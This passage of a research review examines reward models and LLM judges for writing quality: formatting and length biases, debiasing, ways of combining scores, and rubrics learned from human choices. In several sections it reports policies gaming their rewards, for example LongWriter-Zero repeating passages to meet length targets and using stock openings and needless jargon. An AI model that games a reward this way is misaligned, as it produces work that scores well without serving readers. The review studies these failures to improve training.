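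Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, but that is the wrong target if formatting helps readers. No people judged these pairs, so the study doesn't show what the right target would be. Removing a link can also remove information.

These percentages are also a poor measure of how strong a preference is. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so if bold type adds just 0.05 to every score, the bold version will win 100% of comparisons between otherwise identical answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, though, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to only a 51% chance of winning a person's vote. A reward model could therefore score the bold version higher 98% of the time without exaggerating people's taste for bold. Skew has the same problem because it counts any lead, however small. To show exaggeration, the researchers would have to compare the average score gap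 with the gap implied by human votes on the same pairs.

The clearest model preference that people don't share is for vague answers, which several kinds of model preferred and the three expert readers usually rejected. GPT-4 Turbo's consistent choice of emojis is probably also its own, since emojis made almost no difference to human votes in Arena's regression. Zhang and colleagues say that GPT-4 likes emojis and links and people do not, but their own figures are weaker evidence and don't quite support this. People's preferred answers contained emojis slightly more often than rejected ones (0.73% against 0.62%), and links too (1.20% against 1.08%). The claim may be left over from the preprint, in which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave the 0.73% figure as 0.073%.

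### How little biased data it takes

A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed answers containing bold type or lists. A reward model trained on these pairs chose the version with a list 51.0% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer differed only in having a list. Adding about 100 such pairs (0.14% of the data) raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold examples raised the rate for bold type from 57.5% to 88.0%.

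The experiment made the bias easy to learn because only formatting could explain the added labels, and nothing in the filtered data contradicted that explanation. In ordinary data, formatted answers also lose some comparisons, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

The effect on finished answers was also smaller than those percentages suggest. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 write up to 256 answers to each prompt and used a reward model biased towards bold type and lists to select the best. The share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% with one candidate to 51.9% with 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. With 256 candidates, at least one should usually have had bold type, and a reward model that gave bold type a large bonus would have selected an answer with it whenever one was available. Other differences between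 the answers must often have outweighed the bonus.

Training can amplify a reward model's small bonus for formatting. Bold type and lists became more common when the policy wrote new answers for the reward model to rank in each of several rounds than when it did so in a single round with the same number of prompts. Both formats became somewhat more common even with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

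### Training a bias out again

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with additional training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The winner stayed the same, so further training on these pairs taught the reward model to associate the feature with losing. They used between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and added some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features.

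The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

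Agreement with people clearly improved for vagueness and jargon. It may have got slightly worse for structure and sycophancy, though both changes could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the method always lowers the reward for the feature, which helps when people dislike it. But the reward models already rewarded structure about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less, so lowering the reward for either would move the models further from people's choices.

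The results for length show why skew alone is a poor measure of success. After the repair, the reward models chose longer answers much less often, at a rate closer to people's, but they agreed with people about individual pairs only slightly more often than before.

The repaired models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, which suggests that the repair did not harm their other abilities. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure, and they did not train a policy with the repaired models.

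Zhang and colleagues tested a different repair. They gave the reward model two outputs, training one to correlate with the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and discarded the first after training. This cut the preference for bold type from 89.0% to 54.5% with little change in the RewardBench score. Deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model. But the two-output method is meant to make the reward model indifferent to formatting, so if people find some bold type useful, it removes that preference too.

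### When the user asks for a particular style

A reward model that perfectly matched average taste could still misjudge answers for someone who asks for something different. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, varying their formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then rewrote each prompt four times, once to suit each answer. For example, a request to define armed robbery might become a request for a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers.

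The best model preferred the answer in the requested style to one in another style 70% of the time, but ranked it first out of four only 49% of the time. On writing tasks, where answers averaged 1,454 tokens, the best small reward model scored 68% and 45% on the same two measures. When Zhou and Li paraphrased the request in two more ways, that reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

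Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the examples, so some of the "errors" may be arguable. Still, a reward model that ranks the wrong style first half the time would often push a policy away from what the user asked for.

### Do longer reports get higher marks from LLM judges?

LLM judges may also favour length, as GPT-4o did in LFQA-HP-1M. Newer evidence comes from *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten AI systems wrote research reports on Chinese companies, industries and policies. Two LLM judges checked each report against a list of analyses that professional reports usually contain. The score, from 0 to 100, measures completeness, not whether the analysis is correct or pleasant to read.

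Both judges gave longer reports higher scores. In the regression, doubling a report's length was associated with 6.4 more points from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4.0 more from GPT-6-luna. Wang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that length itself raises scores. A longer report has room for more of the required analyses, and systems that do more research may also write more.

They tested padding by adding 40% more text to 30 reports, either irrelevant material or duplicated paragraphs. This raised scores by at most 1.1 points on average compared with marking the unaltered reports again, an increase that could be due to chance. Deleting the passages that answered one question had a far larger effect, cutting that question's score from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek. These judges seem to have responded mainly to content, perhaps because they had to find a passage for each item on the list.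 Bharadwaj and colleagues' LLM judges only had to say which answer was better, and length was one of the features on which they differed most from people.

The padding test used 30 reports, so it could have missed a gain of up to about three points, roughly what DeepSeek's regression would predict for that much extra text. The padding was also easy to recognise. A policy trained to score well with an LLM judge would be more likely to add plausible, on-topic sentences, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

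## How can scores for structure, style and readability be added to a reward?

A reward model gives one number for a whole answer, so its developers can't easily tell how much good structure raises that number or change the effect. They can instead score several qualities separately and combine the scores. But if they choose the formula carelessly, the quality they gave the most weight can have almost no effect on the reward.

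### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Each *r* is a score for one quality, and each *w* is its weight. One example is the factuality reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which includes a judge term.

Suppose a reward gives coherence a weight of 0.9 and the number of supported claims a weight of 0.1:

| Answer | Coherence (0 to 1) | Supported claims | Reward |
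|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 0.8 | 12 | 0.72 + 1.2 = 1.92 |
| Jumbled | 0.6 | 20 | 0.54 + 2.0 = 2.54 |

The jumbled answer gets the higher total score even though coherence has nine times the weight, because claim counts are spread over a much wider range. The answers differ by 0.18 points for coherence and 0.80 points for claims. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this problem as a weakness of GRPO, the training algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. *Decomposer* (2026), a project on turning music into computer programs, also warns against adding scores before comparing answers.

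The usual remedy is to normalise each score before adding it. For each quality, the program subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. With only two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1. The orderly answer then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the jumbled one earns −0.8, so the weights have their intended effect. In the *MO-GRPO* experiments on translation and instruction-following, this change consistently prevented reward hacking.

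Normalising each score separately also distinguishes an answer that is better in several ways from one that is better in only one. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail scores. One answer fails both tests, for a total of 0, while the other passes one or both, for a total of 1 or 2. Normalising the totals gives the better answer 0.71 in either case. Normalising each score before adding them gives it 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both.

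But normalising can magnify trivial differences. If the coherence scores in the table were 0.80 and 0.79, the orderly answer would still get the full +1. When all the answers to a prompt are about equally coherent, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise, and training will give that noise as much weight as a real difference.

Weighted sums also let strength in one quality make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, an answer with a precision of 0.6 and a coherence of 1 scores 0.80, while one with a precision of 0.9 and a coherence of 0.6 scores 0.75. Developers who don't want this can set a minimum precision. If coherence counts only when precision is at least 0.8, the first answer's reward falls to 0.30.

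*R2-Write* (2026) trains models to reflect and revise as they write. It scores both the model's reasoning and its final answer, but counts the reasoning score only if the answer's score is above zero. This stops a model from earning credit for well-structured reasoning that leads to a bad answer.

Setting a minimum precision score also causes problems. If the minimum were 0.8, answers scoring 0.79 and 0.81 would get very different rewards, even though the fact-checker could easily be wrong by more than 0.02. A short answer with a few safe claims would pass, so the reward probably needs a minimum for completeness too.

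### Separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

Researchers tried to reward good order well before today's chatbots. In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) trained a reward to score how well sentences follow one another. Models trained with it produced more coherent and less repetitive text than models trained with commonly used scores. A reward like this could in principle score the orderly leaf answer above the jumbled one.

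Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, combined several learned rewards for answers of about a paragraph. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, starts with people marking the errors in each answer. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers in pairs. The researchers then trained three reward models:

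- **Relevance:** +1 or −1 for each clause, depending on whether it is free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.
- **Factuality:** +1 or −1 for each sentence, depending on whether the source passages support it.
- **Completeness:** one score for the whole answer.

The standard weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. A KL penalty kept the policy, a small model called T5-large, close to its original behaviour. The researchers then changed only the relevance weight:

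| Relevance weight | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Length, compared with the standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 111% |

These small changes may have had such large effects because they can determine whether an irrelevant sentence raises or lowers the total reward. At the standard weights, an irrelevant two-clause sentence copied from a source earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for each clause, a total of −0.1. With the relevance weight at 0.2, the total is +0.1, so the policy gains by including the sentence. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts of text from the sources.

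The scores in the table come from the same reward models used to train the new model, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better answers. But people who judged answers to 200 questions also found fewer factual errors in the new model's answers than in those from a model trained on ordinary pairwise preferences. They rated the new model's answers as more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. For overall quality, the new model won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

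The method did little to reduce irrelevance, repetition and incoherence compared with the model before reinforcement learning. One reward model covered all three faults, so we can't tell whether the policy learned anything about coherence from it. The reward model also misclassified 30% of clauses, often because it misjudged whether background information was relevant.

### Handling structure outside the reward

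Developers can avoid setting a weight for structure in the reward by teaching structure through examples instead. In *FoRAG*, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write an outline before answering a question from web pages. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, first choosing a pattern such as "cause and effect" or "compare and contrast". Reinforcement learning then rewarded only factual accuracy.

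On a set of English questions, GPT-4 rated 52% of answers coherent when the model had learned from older example answers, and 98% when it had learned from the outlined ones. The share of answers rated factual as a whole fell from 88% to 80%, but the share of factual sentences barely changed. The answers had more than doubled in length, which gave them more room for mistakes. After training with the factuality reward, 89% of answers were factual and 99% were coherent, so the reward improved accuracy without harming coherence.

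Most of the gain in coherence came from the new training answers. A version trained on the same answers but without outlining first was coherent 98% of the time in English and 85% in Chinese. In Chinese, the version with outlines reached 91%, and the version trained on the older answers reached 43%. GPT-4 both wrote the new answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured its own style. Its coherence ratings agreed with people's on 91.5% of 200 Chinese answers, but agreement that high is easy to reach if nearly all the answers are coherent.

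### Rewarding an essay's organisation

In *Align to Structure*, Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) made structure part of the reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 26,000 prompts for formal essays and tried two rewards.

For one reward, a larger language model marks each essay from 0 to 5 for logical flow, organisation and balance. An essay does well on organisation if it moves from general ideas to specific ones and each section supports the main argument. The reward is the average of the three marks, with a deduction for essays that are too short:

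*R* = average mark × [1 − α × max(0, (*target length* − *length*) / *target length*)]

An essay with scores of 4, 2 and 3 has an average of 3. If it is half the target length and α is 0.5, its reward is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. Essays longer than the target receive no length penalty.

The other reward measures how human the essay's structure looks. A program divides the essay into phrases and labels the relations between them, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. A classifier uses these patterns and the text to estimate the probability that a person wrote the essay. The reward is that probability plus a bonus for words that belong to patterns more typical of human writing. In the researchers' illustration, each pattern adds half a point, while the classifier's score can't exceed 1. If the same rule applies to an essay with dozens of such patterns, the bonuses would far outweigh the classifier's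 score.

GPT-4o then compared essays of about 700 tokens on 1,000 prompts. It picked essays from both structure-trained models more often than those from the original model or a version trained with a general reward model. The reward for human-like structure helped most. The widest margin in any pairing was 67% to 33%. Both structure-trained models' summaries of long government reports also overlapped slightly more with experts' summaries than the original model's did.

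Kim and colleagues did not have people compare the essays, because they considered human judgments of such long texts slow and inconsistent. In the first version of *Align to Structure*, they suggest larger human assessments as a next step. They checked the larger model's marks against human grades for high-school essays and found correlations of 0.47 for coherence, 0.44 for organisation and 0.39 for balance. The coherence mark therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in grades, so a policy could raise its marks substantially without writing better essays.

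Part of what the policy learned from those marks was to use more signposting, such as "therefore", "moreover" and headings like "Claim 1". One sample essay in the paper was supposed to argue against the view that there is no universal right or wrong. Its last four paragraphs open with "For instance", "Moreover", "However" and "In conclusion", but the conclusion concedes that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective". Neither reward checks facts, and a longer sample falsely describes John Stuart Mill as a leading relativist. These are only two essays by a very small model, but they show that a text can look organised even when its argument is unsound.

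The two rewards were almost uncorrelated. Kim and colleagues see them as complementary, and training with one after the other produced slightly better results. But two good measures of structure would probably correlate at least a little, so one or both may miss much of what readers mean by a well-organised essay.

### Rewarding length, writing quality and format

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write texts of up to several thousand words. They used real requests in English and Chinese and combined three scores:

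- **Length:** Another model estimates a suitable range of words for each request. An answer within the range scores 1, a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit, and a longer one loses marks gradually. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so an essay of 1,350 words scores 0.5.
- **Writing quality:** A reward model trained on people's choices between texts gives one score for fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
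- **Format:** A program checks that the output has one section of planning and one of finished text, and penalises repetition.

The researchers found that a plain average could let length or format dominate, so they normalised each score within its group of answers:

*A* = (*A*length + *A*writing + *A*format) / 3

They trained the model further on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, and then trained the policy with GRPO for 150 steps, without a KL penalty.

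The trained model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing tasks, almost the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B (8.68). On Arena-Write, the researchers' own set of 100 tasks, its rating was 1,447, compared with 1,343 for the two closest rivals. Qwen2.5-72B judged the Arena-Write responses, and the researchers had built their writing reward model from the same model. Any bias shared by the judge and the reward model would raise the trained model's rating.

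GPT-4.1 also preferred LongWriter-Zero to each of six other models on about 200 requests, with win rates from 62% to 98%. Three people with undergraduate degrees compared it with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did but still preferred LongWriter-Zero overall. This is better evidence than *Align to Structure* provides, though three readers can't represent the range of tastes in long-form writing.

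None of these results show that the combination of scores was responsible, because Wu, Bai and colleagues did not train a version that left out one of the three scores or weighted them differently. They did test planning and additional training on books. The Arena-Write rating was 668 without either, 1,221 with planning alone and 1,447 with both.

The policy also learned to exploit the reward. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", which the writing reward model scored highly. It repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length, and used sophisticated terms where they added nothing. The researchers improved their checks for repetition, but say that they did not eliminate the problem.

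A ghost story in the paper contradicts itself, although the request asked for "clear logic". The narrator remembers their mother humming lullabies and rocking them to sleep, but a paragraph later we learn that she died giving birth to the narrator. None of the three scores directly measures consistency, and a single score for writing quality can be high even when the plot is impossible.

### Can a readability formula be gamed?

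Flesch Reading Ease is an older relative of the Flesch–Kincaid grade, with higher scores for easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The sentence "As the days shorten, the tree stops replacing the chlorophyll that breaks down" scores about 76. Here are the same words in three pieces:

> As the days shorten. The tree stops replacing the chlorophyll. That breaks down.

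The score rises to about 85, although the first piece is no longer a sentence and the last seems to mean that something else breaks down. Using this formula as a reward would encourage a policy to write this way.

In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) used the formula to train a program that edits documents, mostly essays by learners of English. The reward also included scores for grammar and for perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The grammar score should discourage fragments like those above, but the program could also raise its readability score by deleting text. According to an automatic measure, the edited documents kept 93% of the original meaning with a penalty for changes in meaning, and 62% without it.

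The final version raised the average readability score from 49.8 to 59.4. Adding two full stops raised the score by about as much in the leaf example, so the gain alone doesn't show that the documents became easier to read. People rated the edits 4.4 out of 5 for quality and 4.9 for preserving meaning, which suggests that the program wasn't just splitting sentences. A better test would be to ask readers questions about both versions and time their answers.

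*ALaRM* (2024), which adds specific rewards to a general one, considered a readability score but chose a grammar checker because it gave more consistent results. Grammar is a narrower goal than readability, but a policy that raises its grammar score has probably corrected some mistakes.

### Who sets the weights?

Researchers usually choose the weight of each score themselves. Even equal weights, as in LongWriter-Zero, are a choice, since nothing suggests that readers care as much about format as about writing quality. The choice gets harder with more scores. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026), a paper on training models to write scientific articles, lists coverage, structure, coherence, factuality and correct citations as properties to reward.

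Weights estimated from people's votes can make a reward favor worse answers. In the regression on LFQA-HP-1M, relevance had a weight of −0.31, probably because it overlapped with completeness and coherence. That weight is harmless in a formula that predicts votes on existing answers, but in a reward it would encourage the policy to stray from the question.

A more direct approach is to train a model with each of several sets of weights and have people compare the results. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained a model with each of their three relevance weights. They read 30 examples themselves and found the expected differences in 24, but they didn't ask other people which setting produced the best answers. Repeating the training for every set of weights would take a lot of compute with a large model, though developers could start with a small one.

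### Can one set of weights suit a report and a story?

The same reward probably wouldn't suit both reports and fiction, because a feature can be a strength in one and a fault in the other. A report should usually give its main point early and then support it, and the organisation score in *Align to Structure* rewards this. A detective story usually shouldn't reveal the murderer at the start. Kim and colleagues trained their models only on formal essays, so their results can't show how the reward would affect fiction.

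LongWriter-Zero used the same three scores for every kind of writing. It clearly trailed the best models in only one of six WritingBench categories, literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and Qwen3-235B scored 8.7. The gap is small and could have causes other than the uniform scoring, but stock openings and needless technical terms would do more harm in a story than in a business report.

Even essays don't all need the same structure. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and language models on public debates and found that the models' essays were more likely to open with a thesis, move on to support and end with a proposal. In the *New York Times* part of the data, the models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people. Rewarding a single structure could make models' essays even more uniform. The classifier in *Align to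 Structure* might help, since it rewards patterns from human writing, but it could also teach a model to imitate the average human essay.

One solution is to let the reward depend on the request. LongWriter-Zero does this for length, with a target of at most 300 words for a social media post and several thousand for a business plan. *Writer-R1* (2026) generates separate criteria for each prompt, so a story and a report can have different ones. It adds up the marks and divides by the maximum possible total. A criterion marked out of 10 can therefore affect the reward twice as much as one marked out of 5, even though the formula has no explicit weights.

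## How can human judgments be turned into rubrics and writing scores?

Writer-R1 adapts its criteria to each request, but a language model generates them, so they may not match what readers care about. Other researchers have tried to learn criteria from experts' choices between research reports, writers' edits of AI prose, and readers' preferences among stories.

### Rubrics learned from choices between reports

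A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Experts can write a good one for a particular question, but writing thousands would be slow and expensive. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had experts choose between reports, and trained a model to write rubrics that agree with those choices.

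One dataset contains 5,651 research questions in Chinese and English, with two AI-written reports on each. At least three of 16 experts, all with a master's degree or higher, read each pair and picked the better report, and the majority vote decided the winner. The guidelines recommended spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

The rubric generator sees only the question. It writes about 13 criteria and gives each a weight. For a report on common network failures, for example, it gave a weight of 5 to having a clear structure, 3 to explaining technical terms clearly, and −2 to listing failures without analysing them. An LLM judge marks each report on each criterion, and a program rescales the marks to run from 0 to 1 and takes their weighted average:

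*S* = Σ(*w* · *v*) / Σ*w*

Here *w* is a criterion's weight and *v* is the report's mark on it. This is an invented example with three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Organisation | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain sentences | 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Score *S* | | 0.65 | 0.73 |

This rubric earns +1 if the experts preferred B and −1 if they preferred A. A rubric with weights of 5, 1 and 1 would instead put A ahead, 0.76 to 0.71, so the experts' choices can train the generator on how much each quality should count. A language model also gives the generator up to 4 points based on whether the rubric is sensible, and the generator loses a point if the format is invalid.

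Lv and colleagues kept about a tenth of the questions for testing. This is how often each method scored the experts' preferred report higher:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 chooses a report without a rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B writes the rubric, before training | 58.5% |
| The same model, trained only on the language model's marks | 61.5% |
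| The same model, trained only on experts' choices | 64.8% |
| The same model, trained on both | 65.7% |

The experts' choices seem to matter most. Adding the language model's marks gained less than one point, or about five of roughly 565 test pairs, which could easily be chance. The advantage over GPT-5's rubrics is only about five points, but it is probably real, since a smaller Qwen model also reached 65.2% after training.

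The generator may have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. They treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed with each other on pairs, as a practical upper limit on accuracy, but the generator has to match the majority of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's choice. The limit would be 71.4% only if the experts all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. If all pairs were equally difficult, that level of agreement would mean each expert picked the text experts tend to prefer about 83% of the time, and the majority would pick it 92% of the time. The true limit is probably between 71.4% and 92%.

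### What the report rubrics leave out

Under the guidelines, the experts were not to favour a report for its length, headings, bold type or number of citations. If the reports had different strengths, the experts were to put fit with the question first, then usefulness, then completeness, then coherence. Because they made considered judgments under these instructions, rubrics learned from their choices may give coherence less weight than ordinary readers would.

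Reviewers and a language model had also removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. This made the experts' choices more informative about other qualities, but it left the generator with few examples in which accuracy decided the vote. The LLM judge can't check accuracy against sources either, because it receives only the question, the criterion and the report. A developer who trained on these rubrics would still need a separate factuality reward.

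The weights also come partly from the generator's prompt, which assigns 5 to essential criteria, 3 or 4 to important ones and 1 or 2 to optional ones, rather than entirely from the experts. The prompt includes an instruction to penalize errors, although Lv and colleagues write that the generator learned to include penalties without explicit supervision.

A rubric can also rank two reports correctly for a poor reason. If preferred reports often happened to contain tables, the generator would earn a reward for asking for a table even where one wasn't useful. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which trains a similar generator, sets and measures two separate goals for rubrics, which are to tell responses apart and to be faithful to the task.

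Lv and colleagues then used their rubrics to train a research system, Tongyi-DeepResearch, and tested it on the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench. Its overall score rose from 41.8 to 49.3, and its readability score from 44.5 to 50.8. Training with GPT-5's rubrics instead led to scores of 43.4 and 46.5. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned all these scores, and nobody asked the experts whether they preferred the new reports.

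The size of the gain is also hard to explain. GPT-5's rubrics predicted experts' choices much better than the general rubric did, but training with them raised the score by only half a point more. The learned rubrics were only slightly more accurate than GPT-5's, yet they raised the score by another six points. Small improvements in a rubric may add up over many training steps, but scores could also vary between training runs, and the paper gives a single result for each rubric.

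### Learning from writers' edits

A choice between two texts is a crude way to teach prose style, because the texts can differ in dozens of ways and both may be bad. An edit shows which words a writer objected to and how the writer would replace them.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers, nearly all with a graduate degree in creative writing or studying for one, to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned each to a category. The most common problems were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). The rest included overwrought prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses. One writer complained that the models kept using phrases like "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do. About three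 quarters of the edits replaced text with something of similar length, while 18% mainly cut text and 8% mainly added it.

The writers agreed more about what was wrong than about how to fix it. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about six. All three objected to a phrase that described numbers as "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One cut it down so that the numbers only stared back, another replaced it with a new image, and the third deleted it.

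*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) turned an expanded set of these edits into training data for a reward model, with the edited paragraph as the preferred example and the original as the rejected one. Because both versions describe the same scene, the reward model can't rely on one having a better subject. It also learns to predict the scores from 1 to 10 that the writer gave the paragraph before and after editing. The writers scored their own edits, so the improvement in those scores may be inflated. But in the earlier study, writers mostly preferred text that other writers had edited, which supports treating the edited version as better.

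### Why existing models did badly

To test the new reward model, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which contains 4,729 comparisons. The table shows how often the best edit-trained model and three existing models chose the text labelled as better, in per cent:

| Texts compared | Who decided which is better | Edit-trained | Skywork-Reward | GPT-4o | o3 |
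|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors and AI imitations | Nobody (the author's text counts as better) | 99.8 | 90.3 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Experts | 80.6 | 68.1 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
| AI paragraphs before and after editing | Professional writers | 72.6 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Award-winning authors and student imitations | Nobody (the author's text counts as better) | 67.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
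| Creative writing on Chatbot Arena | Public votes | 51.0 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 60.5 | 40.9 | 64.3 |

Two other language models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 51.7% and 46.0%. A model with strong preferences can still average near 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the award-winning author's text more than nine times in ten. It also tended to reverse the writers' rankings of edited paragraphs. Skywork-Reward had scored 93% on RewardBench, which mostly tests how well answers follow instructions. That skill is little help in picking the well-written text when both follow the instruction.

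The edit-trained model's average also overstates how well it judges writing. Pangram, an AI detector, identified every award-winning author correctly, so a perfect score on that dataset doesn't require judging quality. Without that dataset, the edit-trained model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, so the lead shrinks from ten points to about four.

On public votes, the edit-trained model did no better than guessing, and all three existing models beat it. It seems to have learned the taste of trained writers, which differs from that of general readers. Noisy votes could also partly explain this result, since no model reached 60% accuracy on this dataset.

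### Did writers like the chosen edits?

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could pick out good revisions. They generated 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, and used models trained on the writers' edits to revise each one 20 times. They discarded revisions that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked sets containing the draft, the highest-scoring revision, and a random revision from those that remained. Three writers ranked each set.

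The revision the reward model scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting the highest-scoring revision, not from revision alone. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons overall, and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. A good reward model should show this pattern, because small differences in its scores should mean little.

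The reward model may also have learned to score shorter text higher, since writers cut passages more often than they added them. In one published example, the winning revision is about a third shorter than the draft. Such cuts could improve overwritten fiction but would harm a report that needs detail.

### Learning from stories

The edited paragraphs were at most 400 words long, so they show little of plot or character. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on complete stories, averaging about 3,000 words. Each of the test's 1,133 items has one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored highest among existing models, at 66.3%. The best existing reward model scored 49.7%, and the model trained on writers' edits scored 24.0%. That model had recognised award-winning authors almost perfectly, but the human stories in this test come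 from an online writing forum, and training on single paragraphs evidently didn't help it judge whole stories.

People ranked the stories from scratch in only 230 of the 1,133 items. In another 394, four language models had already ranked them, and annotators kept that ranking if they couldn't decide. In the remaining 509, a person wrote one of the four stories, and annotators only confirmed that it was the best. GPT-4o's score therefore partly measures its agreement with other language models. Existing models did much worse on the items with a human story, which suggests that they prefer AI fiction.

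Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 94,000 pairs from four sources:

| Pair | Approximate number | Story that counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Two published stories of a similar kind | 6,000 | The one with more readers |
| A human story and an AI rewrite of it | 30,000 | The human story |
| Two AI stories, one written with a human story as a guide | 10,000 | The guided story |
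| Two other AI stories | 48,000 | The one a language model prefers, or the larger model's |

The better version of StoryReward, built on the small Qwen3-8B model, scored 75.0% on the test, while a version built on Llama scored 61.4%, below GPT-4o. Only the 6,000 pairs of published stories are based on readers' choices, and readers may choose a story for its title or author. Replacing these pairs with AI stories lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which could be chance, while replacing the rewrites lowered it by 5.1 points. The model apparently gained most from pairs that rank a human story above an AI rewrite of it. The researchers checked that ranking on only 20 examples.

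Some of the rewriting prompts ask for more poetic language or more of the characters' inner thoughts, and the results still count as worse. StoryReward may therefore learn to give lower scores to the way language models embellish a story, but it could also penalise a successful poetic passage.

Training on human and AI text can also make a reward model less accurate. When Xia and colleagues first used the original human stories as the preferred continuations, test accuracy fell below 30%. They suspect the model had learned to recognise superficial signs of human writing, so they replaced the human stories with AI stories written using a human story as a guide.

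In a more practical test, Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a third settled their disagreements. Each reward model then chose one story per premise, and the researchers compared the choices using the human rankings. StoryReward chose a worse story than its rival in fewer than 30% of cases. The remaining cases include ties in which both chose the same story, so StoryReward may have won less than 70% of the time.

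### Cost, taste and evidence

| Method | Human work | Whose taste | Who judged the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rubrics | About 17,000 comparisons, or 2,800 to 4,200 hours at the recommended pace | Experts following guidelines | An LLM judge |
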